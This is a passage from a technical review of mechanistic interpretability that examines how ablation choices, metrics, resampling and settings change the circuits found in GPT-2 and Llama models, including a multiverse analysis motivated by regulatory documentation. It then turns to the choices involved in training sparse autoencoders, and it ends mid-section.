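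Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text never does. On normal prompts, the name movers directed 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise added, they directed 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Swapping the names instead kept the usual pattern, with the names exchanged, so Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible.

The choice of metric also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda detected. Negative name movers lower the probability of the correct name, but after the swap that probability averaged only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. Zhang and Nanda detected both when they used the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

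The choice of which word to corrupt also made a large difference. These experiments changed the second "John" and missed most of the three name movers. Changing the two names in the first clause instead let almost every method detect all three. The scores trace whatever differs between the two prompts, so changing a different word traces different information through the model.

These choices also affected a better-known claim. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise and reported that language models recall facts mainly in the MLPs of their early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, a larger model, with swapped prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 almost disappeared. They don't conclude that the peak was an illusion. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the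 sharper peak.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed only the way of testing it. They list six choices in an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths;
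- what value to put in place of the original activity;
- whether to ablate at all token positions or only some;
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it in a corrupted run;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

Seven earlier circuit studies had used seven different combinations.

Ablating edges instead of components raised the circuit's score. With edge ablation at specific token positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%. Taking the replacement value from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average over many tended to lower the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some scores fell below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Miller and colleagues point out that such results would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in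 their circuit, and might have led them to a different one.

A circuit's score can even depend on whether analysts average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

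On single prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of these extremes harmless. The score divides by the full model's logit difference, so it can become huge when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because it had been compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge is therefore left out of the circuit if researchers test it by substituting its value from another input, which changes nothing, but included if they set it to zero, which destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had tested three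 circuit-discovery algorithms that used values from other inputs, but had compared the results with the circuit defined by setting edges to zero, and all three seemed to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly when compared with the circuit defined by substituting values from other inputs.

The choice of replacement value therefore partly determines which question is being tested, as did the different readings of the red-card hypothesis. On the indirect-object task, zero ablation tests both how the model knows that a name should come next and how it picks the name, while mean ablation tests only the second. Two teams using different ablations could therefore find different circuits and both be correct.

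### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it varies. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the latter trained to follow instructions. Besides the indirect-object task, they used subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, and greater-than, where it must name a year later than the one in the prompt.

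They ran EAP-IG on prompts that they varied in three ways. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, just as the NARPS organisers had resampled their teams, made new datasets from the same kind of prompt, and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits, with the circuit error in parentheses. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

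| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
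| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | |
| Agreement | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | |
| Published average | | 0.561 (0.440) | 0.790 (0.300) | 0.799 (0.150) |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The other 28% or so is a lot of change for a dataset that contains only prompts from the original one.

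Part of the reason is that the same edge matters more on some prompts than on others. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that an edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. At those levels, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact scores and at least 10% for EAP. If the scores of the 20th and 21st edges differ by 2%, their order is close to random, so keeping the top 20 edges could produce a different circuit with another sample of prompts.

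The averages in the bottom row are not directly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Across the five model and task combinations that all three columns share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap result looks even worse. GPT-2 small's perfect 1.00 on agreement is less impressive than it seems, because its circuit there had only one edge. No other circuit reached 0.8 under the bootstrap, the minimum index that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest.

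They conclude that circuits are more robust to new wording than to sampling noise, but the errors make this doubtful. On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits had an average error of 0.66 under the bootstrap but only 0.15 on new datasets. Resampling can't explain this gap, because the same method also had an error of 0.65 in a separate experiment on fixed data. The original and new datasets probably differed in some other way, such as size or how the prompts were made, which could also have affected the overlap. The table is good evidence that circuits change under resampling, but only weak evidence that paraphrasing changes them less.

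Méloux and colleagues also report that circuits are less stable in larger models. But they compared GPT-2 small with two closely related Llama models, which differ from GPT-2 small in much more than size, so the comparison can't establish a trend.

### Circuits from different settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The table shows the results for the instruction-trained Llama. The number of edges shared with the median circuit can be calculated from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

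| Scoring, averaging and replacement value | Greater-than: edges (shared) | Jaccard | Error | Indirect object: edges (shared) | Jaccard | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 23 (15) | 0.417 | 0.20 | 3 (2) | 0.286 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted prompt | 17 (4) | 0.098 | 0.20 | 12 (2) | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupted prompt | 10 (3) | 0.086 | 0.20 | 6 (6) | 1.000 | 0.69 |
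| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 28 (28) | 1.000 | 0.19 | 7 (2) | 0.182 | 0.72 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean per position | 33 (14) | 0.298 | 0.41 | 6 (6) | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 (16) | 0.571 | 0.20 | 7 (2) | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Gradient at the two end points only, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 (13) | 0.419 | 0.20 | 9 (1) | 0.071 | 0.69 |

The lowest overlap on the greater-than task, 0.086, comes from changing both the replacement value and the averaging. Changing only the replacement value gave a circuit of 16 edges, all of which were in the median circuit of 28, so the overlap of 0.571 reflects only the difference in size. Switching from the sum to the median left only three shared edges, so it must have caused most of the disagreement.

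Differences in circuit size can distort the index even more. For the standard Llama model on the indirect-object task, the median circuit had 7 edges, and another setting produced a circuit with 448. The larger circuit contained all 7 edges, yet the index was 0.016.

Six of the seven greater-than circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, although some shared few edges. This suggests that several explanations fit the model's behaviour equally well. On the indirect-object task, every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The two circuits with an overlap of 0.071 therefore both fail to explain the behaviour, and researchers have little reason to expect poor circuits to agree.

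But circuits with equal errors do not always explain the model equally well. On the indirect-object task, the five circuits tested with values from corrupted prompts had 3 to 12 edges and the same error, 0.69. They also matched on a finer measure that compares the whole distribution of outputs. The simplest explanation is that these few edges hardly affected the output, so it did not matter which ones the circuit included. On greater-than, the same five settings gave identical scores on both measures. Méloux and colleagues give no score for a circuit without any edges. If that score were also about 0.20, the greater-than result would be little evidence about competing explanations.

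The table also supports Miller and colleagues' point about ablation. On the indirect-object task, two settings produced the same six edges, but the error was 0.69 with one replacement value and 0.82 with the other.

GPT-2 small gives a better test because its indirect-object circuits had errors of only 0.10 to 0.14. Three settings, which differed in averaging and replacement value, produced the same 20 edges. The scoring method mattered more. One variant of EAP-IG produced a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with those 20 and had a slightly lower error (0.10 compared with 0.11). This is the clearest case in the study of two low-error circuits that barely overlap, though here too an empty circuit would have been a useful comparison.

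Circuits vary within limits. When Méloux and colleagues changed many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and the most common edge appeared in 92%. They acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally and could miss a stable core of important ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a larger study of settings, also found that circuits of a fixed size were more stable than random circuits of the same size.

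### Different wordings may use different circuits

Researchers who average over prompts assume that the model handles all of them the same way. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. An average over both groups would mix the two kinds of circuit in proportions that depend on how many prompts of each kind the researcher had written.

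*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits for one version of a task also work on another. Both circuits remained faithful on the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs. This result is stronger evidence than low overlap because it shows that the circuits also behave differently.

These results seem to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The overlap may have been high because each of their paraphrased datasets contained a similar mix of wordings, which would keep the averages similar even if individual prompts used different circuits.

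Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers every wording of a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways. That may be too pessimistic, since a small number of circuits might cover all the wordings. In their own example, the templates formed only two groups.

A change in edges can also matter less than it appears. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits for two behaviours in the language model Gemma-2-2B and used them to build steering vectors. For each behaviour, it compared the results from two different samples of prompts. The circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.77 and 0.58, but the steering vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means identical). The method averages over many features, so it is insensitive by design to a few changed edges. The instability would hardly matter to someone who only wants to steer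 the model, but it would be a problem for someone who claims that a particular edge carries out the behaviour.

A stable circuit can still be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent within a task, but removing them damaged other tasks as much as the task they were found for. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. Analysts who divide the model more finely may therefore get circuits that are more specific but less consistent.

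### Unstable circuits and unique circuits

Instability describes how much an estimate changes with the data and settings used. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not single out one value. Méloux and colleagues stress that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, so a unique circuit may still exist.

A model could have one correct circuit and still give unstable results. If ten edges have nearly the same true importance and only five fit under the cut-off, the five selected will change with each new sample of prompts. More prompts or a better scoring method would reduce this kind of instability. Wu and colleagues showed that a better scoring method can help when they tested CEAP against EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each step between the two prompts the same weight, as if the edge's activity changed at a constant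 rate, while CEAP weights each step by how much the activity changes. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. This suggests that at least some of the instability came from the method rather than the model.

An algorithm might return the same circuit every time because of its scoring rule, even if another circuit is equally faithful. Testing whether a circuit is unique requires a deliberate search for alternatives.

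In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The search involved no sampling noise, so the explanation is truly non-identifiable under the criteria they used.

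Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by an edge that does nothing, so they probably don't represent 85 rival theories. The different logic gates are harder to dismiss, because they describe different algorithms. In further experiments, larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are far larger and trained on far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

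*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for more than one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt when all other edges were set to zero. They shared 96 of their 2,351 combined edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

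This shows that two largely separate parts of GPT-2 can each do the task alone. Chen and colleagues also claim that such circuits coexist in the model's normal operation, but their evidence is weaker. The search accepts any set of edges that gives the right answers in isolation, so it might assemble one that the full model never uses. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model rated the correct name as more likely on only 46% of prompts, about the rate expected from guessing. Yet the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. Either the 96 missing edges were essential to the second circuit, or it no longer worked with the rest of the model running alongside it.

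## A circuit analysed under 15,840 combinations of settings

The circuit studies described so far changed a few settings at a time. In a single-author preprint of August 2026, Mahale combined seven kinds of choice in one multiverse analysis of GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The EU AI Act motivated the study. It requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions, and a company might offer a circuit as evidence. Mahale wanted to know whether a second competent analyst, using the same model and software, would have filed the same statement.

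### Building the grid

Mahale preregistered the grid and took every option from a published implementation. Four numbers determine how many times the search for a circuit has to run:

- 7 discovery objectives, which tell the algorithm what to look for;
- 22 pairs of an ablation method and a way of corrupting the prompts;
- 2 variants of the prompts;
- 5 random seeds.

That makes 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 runs. Mahale then assessed each run with 4 metrics and 3 thresholds, which gives 1,540 × 12 = 18,480 specifications.

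One of the seven objectives did not run on the software library's standard version of the task. Without it, 1,320 runs and 15,840 specifications remained.

Fewer than half of the 15,840 specifications led to a statement about the model. The threshold rule determines how many edges the circuit keeps, from 10 to 10,000. Mahale set this rule in advance and discarded the specifications that failed it instead of repairing them, which removed 8,279 (52.3%) and left 7,561. The losses were uneven across metrics, so some metrics count for more than others in all the results that follow.

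### From a circuit to a sentence

Two circuits almost never have exactly the same edges, so Mahale needed a rule for when two analyses count as the same finding. A short program reads each circuit and fills in a fixed statement of the kind the Act's documentation calls for. The statement includes, among other things, the circuit's band of layers and size class. Mahale used ordinary code for this step because a language model might describe the same circuit differently if run twice.

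The rule is lenient in that two circuits with no edges in common can receive the same statement. It can also be harsh, because two nearly identical circuits receive different statements if they fall on either side of a boundary between size classes, much as similar brain maps in NARPS fell on different sides of a threshold.

The statements differed in 73.2% of all pairs of specifications, a measure that extends the pairwise disagreement rate from NARPS to more than two possible answers. The most common statement came from 41.1% of the specifications. The two most common statements differed on a basic point, because one placed the mechanism in the early layers and the other placed it in the late layers.

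The choice of metric contributed more to the disagreement than any other setting, but when Mahale compared only specifications that shared a metric, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Standardising the metric across the field would therefore remove less than a fifth of the disagreement.

### Circuits of different sizes

Circuit size affects the disagreement more than any of the seven settings does, although no analyst in this grid chooses it directly. Mahale reports the disagreement separately for each size and compares it with random circuits of the same size.

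| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Disagreement, discovered circuits | Disagreement, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 50 | 519 | 46.4% | 73.1% |
| 100 | 242 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

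Among all pairs of equal size, the discovered circuits disagree 27.5% of the time, or 27.1% if the statement also leaves out the size class. But only about 21% of all pairs are of equal size, based on the counts in the table. The other 79% must therefore disagree about 85% of the time to produce the overall rate of 73.2%. Most of the overall disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes, often a tiny one with a huge one.

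The disagreement is still real, because an analyst who reports ten edges tells the regulator something very different from one who reports ten thousand. But the first remedy to try would be a standard circuit size, which Mahale found would reduce the disagreement more than standardising any of the seven settings.

The 27% figure averages two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which make up 36% of the specifications, never disagree. Among smaller circuits, about 45% of equal-sized pairs disagree.

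Random circuits disagree in about 42% of equal-sized pairs, so the discovered circuits are more consistent than chance. When the pairs were not separated by size, the random circuits appeared more consistent, because large random circuits all look alike. A thousand edges drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 will spread over the layers in nearly the same proportions each time, so the program gives them the same statement.

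The results at 1,000 and 2,000 edges are the most worrying for anyone who wants to rely on circuits. At these sizes, more than half of the pairs of discovered circuits disagree, while random circuits never do. Chance differences between individual edges would average out, so they can't explain this. Some settings must be shifting the circuit towards different layers.

Average accuracy rose with circuit size, from 0.51 to 0.95. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 0.51 is about what guessing would give. A third of the specifications produced ten-edge circuits, so much of the grid describes circuits that hardly do the task. Every option had a precedent, but a combination that produces such a circuit is hard to defend, because a careful analyst would probably have noticed the low accuracy and changed something.

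### Different circuits that do the same job

The median Jaccard index between Mahale's circuits was 4%. Differences in the circuits' sizes explain some of this low overlap, but Méloux and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also found circuits that shared few edges.

Low overlap might not matter if the circuits are different partial views of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue for this reading in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The rule is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them.

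The researchers studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model under each of five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and found a circuit for each set, which made 75 circuits. They used the ACDC algorithm, which goes through the edges and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.

The circuits for different frequency bands had Jaccard indices of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits for the same band overlapped barely more, by 0.013 to 0.032, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new prompts. Without the same-band comparison, a researcher might conclude that models copy rare and common words in different ways.

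To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands' prompts. In the four larger models, circuits answered 88% to 96% of prompts correctly in their own condition and 86% to 95% in the others. The edges common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, and in the largest model they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models.

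This pattern would arise if the model has several routes for the same information. The algorithm would remove one route because another is still available, and small differences between prompts would determine which one it removes. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the resulting differences "phantom specialization".

To check that their test could detect circuits that are not interchangeable, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required the model to copy from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Six models passed a separate check that the two rules relied on different components. In all six, circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, while the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

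One of their main results looks weaker on inspection. They report that edges found in only one band help on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. These edges raised accuracy by 0.12, 0.30, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.76 in the five models, which matches the entire gap between the common core and the full circuit in each. Yet they also report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing once the more widely shared edges are in place. The most likely explanation is that the test added back every edge outside the common core, including many that several bands share. If so, it repeats the test of whole circuits and provides little evidence about the band-specific edges.

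Transfer was also asymmetric. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and tended to contain the others. That is plausible, and the asymmetry mostly reversed on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where the size difference was absent. But even if size explains the gap, the two kinds of circuit are not fully interchangeable.

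The testing method also affects how complete a circuit looks. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the common core this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. Two circuits tested this way could both seem faithful because of connections that neither includes.

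### What a kappa near zero means

Mahale anticipated the objection that the circuits might all implement one mechanism, and answered it with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. For each prompt, a circuit is either right or wrong. If p is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and c is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, then

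κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 1 means the circuits succeed and fail on exactly the same prompts, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, which implies that they would have agreed on about 59.7% by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

The kappa values do not support a conclusion this strong. Suppose two circuits each answer 95 of 100 prompts correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on about 90.5% of prompts by chance, so kappa would be zero even though both do the task well. The two circuits could still share a mechanism, with the errors coming from small disturbances that the ablation introduces around it. Two ten-edge circuits that perform at chance will also have a kappa near zero, because neither contains the mechanism. Kappa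 was between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, so it did not distinguish the circuits that worked from those that didn't.

Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose study Mahale was answering, also report low kappa values, near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. They still call these circuits interchangeable, so a kappa of 0.015 can't refute their view.

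Circuits from the same band agree less than circuits from different bands, which is odd. This may be because two circuits from the same band always come from different draws, and each draw has its own test prompts. If the comparison paired prompts by their position in each set, kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did. Mahale reused the same measures unchanged, so it is also worth checking that each pair of circuits in that study was tested on the same prompts.

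Kappa does matter to someone who wants to explain a particular decision. Two analysts' circuits may each be right on 75% of prompts and fairly summarise how the model usually does the task, but if they fail on different prompts, they will give conflicting accounts of many individual cases. Kappa doesn't show whether the circuits share a mechanism, which needs transfer tests like those on the copying task. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method, so circuits could be interchangeable in the first study and not in the second.

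Mahale had also predicted that the written statements would disagree more often than the circuits' answers, by at least 10 percentage points. The gap was 33 points over all pairs, but it was below 10 at six of the ten circuit sizes. At five of those six it was negative, meaning that the circuits' answers disagreed more often than the statements. Mahale reports both results and warns that the overall figure alone would be misleading.

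### A rule for accepting a claim

Mahale proposes that anyone who files a claim based on a circuit should first measure how far it depends on the settings. The filer would:

1. list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each;
2. publish the code that turns a circuit into a statement;
3. run the whole set and calculate the share of specifications that give the commonest statement, along with the pairwise disagreement rate;
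4. accept the claim at a tolerance α if that share is at least 1 − α;
5. report how many specifications each setting lost, and break down any overall figure by group.

With a tolerance of 10%, for example, 90% of the specifications would have to agree. The most common statement about GPT-2 small reached 41.1% agreement, so it would pass only with a tolerance of 59% or more.

The regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct, which makes the rule practical but also allows uninformative claims to pass. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges always receive the same statement, so they would pass even with a tolerance of zero. The rule would be safer if it also required the claim to differ from the statement that random circuits of the same size receive.

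A filer could also improve the score by wording the claim more vaguely or by listing fewer settings. Citations for every option make it harder to pad the list, but they don't stop a filer from leaving options out. An opponent could include every unusual setting that anyone has published. The breakdown in step 5 offers some protection against this by showing which settings drive the result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), on multiverse analysis in computational social science, recommends using the method to find the conditions under which a finding is stable, weakens or changes direction. A regulator would often find that more useful than a pass or a fail. For example, a claim that holds under every metric but only for circuits above a certain size might still be worth filing with that condition attached.

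The evidence behind the rule comes from one small model and one task, which Mahale considers the limitation most likely to change the numbers. Larger models have more layers and components, so their circuits have more ways to differ, but they might also differ less in practice. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m with three seeds instead of five, for a total of 7 × 22 × 2 × 3 = 924 runs, and promises to report it in a revision whatever the outcome. As of the August preprint, neither the replication nor a second task, already designed, had been run.

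The grid also covers only what one software library offers. It omits optimal ablation, for example, which is a published method. Adding options could raise the 73.2% disagreement rate, or lower it if they usually produced the most common statement. The omissions therefore don't support Mahale's claim that the rate is a lower bound.

### Comparing the figures with NARPS

Pairwise disagreement can reach higher rates when there are more possible answers, so 73.2% can't be compared directly with the NARPS average of 30%. The NARPS teams could answer only yes or no, which limits the rate to about 50%. With six equally common statements, the limit would be 83%.

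A fairer comparison uses a coarser, two-class version of Mahale's statement. On that version, about 73% of the specifications gave one answer and 27% the other, so 39.5% of pairs disagree. That rate is higher than the NARPS average but almost the same as the 39% average for the six hypotheses that were not about the amygdala. On this evidence, the circuit was about as sensitive to the choice of analysis as a contested claim about the brain.

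Even these two numbers measure different things, because Mahale's grid gives every combination equal weight, while NARPS weights each setting by how many teams chose it. Suppose one setting always gives yes and another always gives no. In a grid, each appears in half of the specifications, so about 50% of pairs disagree. If 90% of researchers prefer the first setting, 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs of researchers would disagree. A grid could also understate disagreement among researchers, if they are evenly split over a setting that matters while the grid is full of settings that don't.

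Discarding specifications makes the weights even harder to interpret, because settings that often failed the threshold rule now count for less than settings that rarely did, regardless of how popular or sound they are. The five seeds also count as five specifications, although a seed is a source of random noise that no analyst would defend as a choice.

The two studies also treated null results differently. NARPS counted a "no" from a team that found no significant activity as an answer, while Mahale excluded specifications that failed the threshold rule. If "no claim" had counted as an answer, it would have been the most common, at 52.3%, and the overall disagreement rate would have been about 67% instead of 73.2%.

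On the other hand, all of Mahale's specifications ran in one library, and one program wrote the statement for each, so the grid leaves out the mistakes and differences of interpretation that separated some NARPS teams. Several teams choosing their own methods might agree more than the grid's specifications do, because they would avoid its stranger combinations, or less, because they would also differ in ways the grid doesn't include.

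## Dictionary size and other choices in sparse autoencoders

The circuits described so far are made of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them, which are the same for everyone who studies the model. Many researchers instead work with the features of a sparse autoencoder. But someone has to train the autoencoder first, so two analysts can have different lists of parts before either looks for a circuit.

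### How an autoencoder builds its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, into f(x), a usually much longer list with one number for each feature in the dictionary. Most of these numbers are zero. The decoder has a direction for each feature and adds the directions together, in the proportions given by f(x), to produce an approximation x̂ of the original activation:

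f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

The autoencoder learns the values of W and b, and σ sets low values to zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S that grows with the number or strength of active features. The analyst chooses its weight, λ. Researchers measure the resulting sparsity with L0, the average number of features active per token.

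The penalty can favour features that the model itself does not have. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain this with coloured shapes. In a simplified version, a model's activations have only two numbers. The model adds 1 to the first for anything blue and 1 to the second for anything square, so a blue square gives x = (1, 1). Let S be the sum of the feature strengths, let λ be 0.1, and give every feature a direction of length 1. The autoencoder could then describe the blue square in several ways:

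- "Blue" alone, at strength 1, leaves an error of 1 and costs a penalty of 0.1, for a loss of 1.1.
- "Blue" and "square", each at strength 1, leave no error and cost a penalty of 0.2.
- A combined "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between the other two, leaves no error at strength 1.41 and costs a penalty of 0.14.

A larger dictionary has room for the combined feature, and the penalty favours it, although this model represents only blueness and squareness.

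An analyst who wants to make a claim about a feature has to choose, in order:

1. the layer, and the site within it (the main stream of activations, the MLP output or the attention output);
2. the text that produces the activations for training;
3. the dictionary size;
4. the sparsity level, either through λ or by setting L0 directly;
5. the architecture, which mostly means the way the autoencoder enforces sparsity;
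6. the cut-off above which a feature counts as "on";
7. a way of labelling the features.

Researchers who download a ready-made dictionary, such as one from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, inherit most of the first five choices from whoever trained it. Even with all these choices fixed, two random seeds can produce very different dictionaries. In one test on Llama 3 8B, dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

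### Layer and training text

The choice of layer affects how well a dictionary can work. *Less is Enough* (2026) trained autoencoders on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reconstruction error was consistently highest at layer 8.

The training text has a clearer effect on what an analyst finds. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compared two autoencoders for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chat data. It tested whether each could express the model's refusal direction as a combination of a few interpretable features. The web-text autoencoder could not, and its most relevant feature was coarse and worked less well for steering than the refusal direction itself. The chat-data autoencoder reconstructed the direction better and had more useful refusal features.

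An analyst with only the first dictionary might have concluded that the model has no specific representation of refusal. The post calls its results preliminary and covers one small model, but the comparison is well designed because it kept the model and the target direction the same.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found similarities and differences between dictionaries for Pythia-70m after training them on two general collections of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses features to look for patterns in collections of documents, warns that the training data limit the hypotheses its method can produce.

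A dictionary can also become less reliable on unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives mathematical conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. Real autoencoders met these conditions on the text used for training, but failed them increasingly as the test text became less similar to it. This matters for safety research, where the interesting prompts are often unusual.

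### What changes with dictionary size

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

If larger dictionaries only split the features of smaller ones, dictionaries of different sizes would contain the same information at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues tested the stronger idea that a large enough dictionary would yield a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature can be broken down further). They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768.

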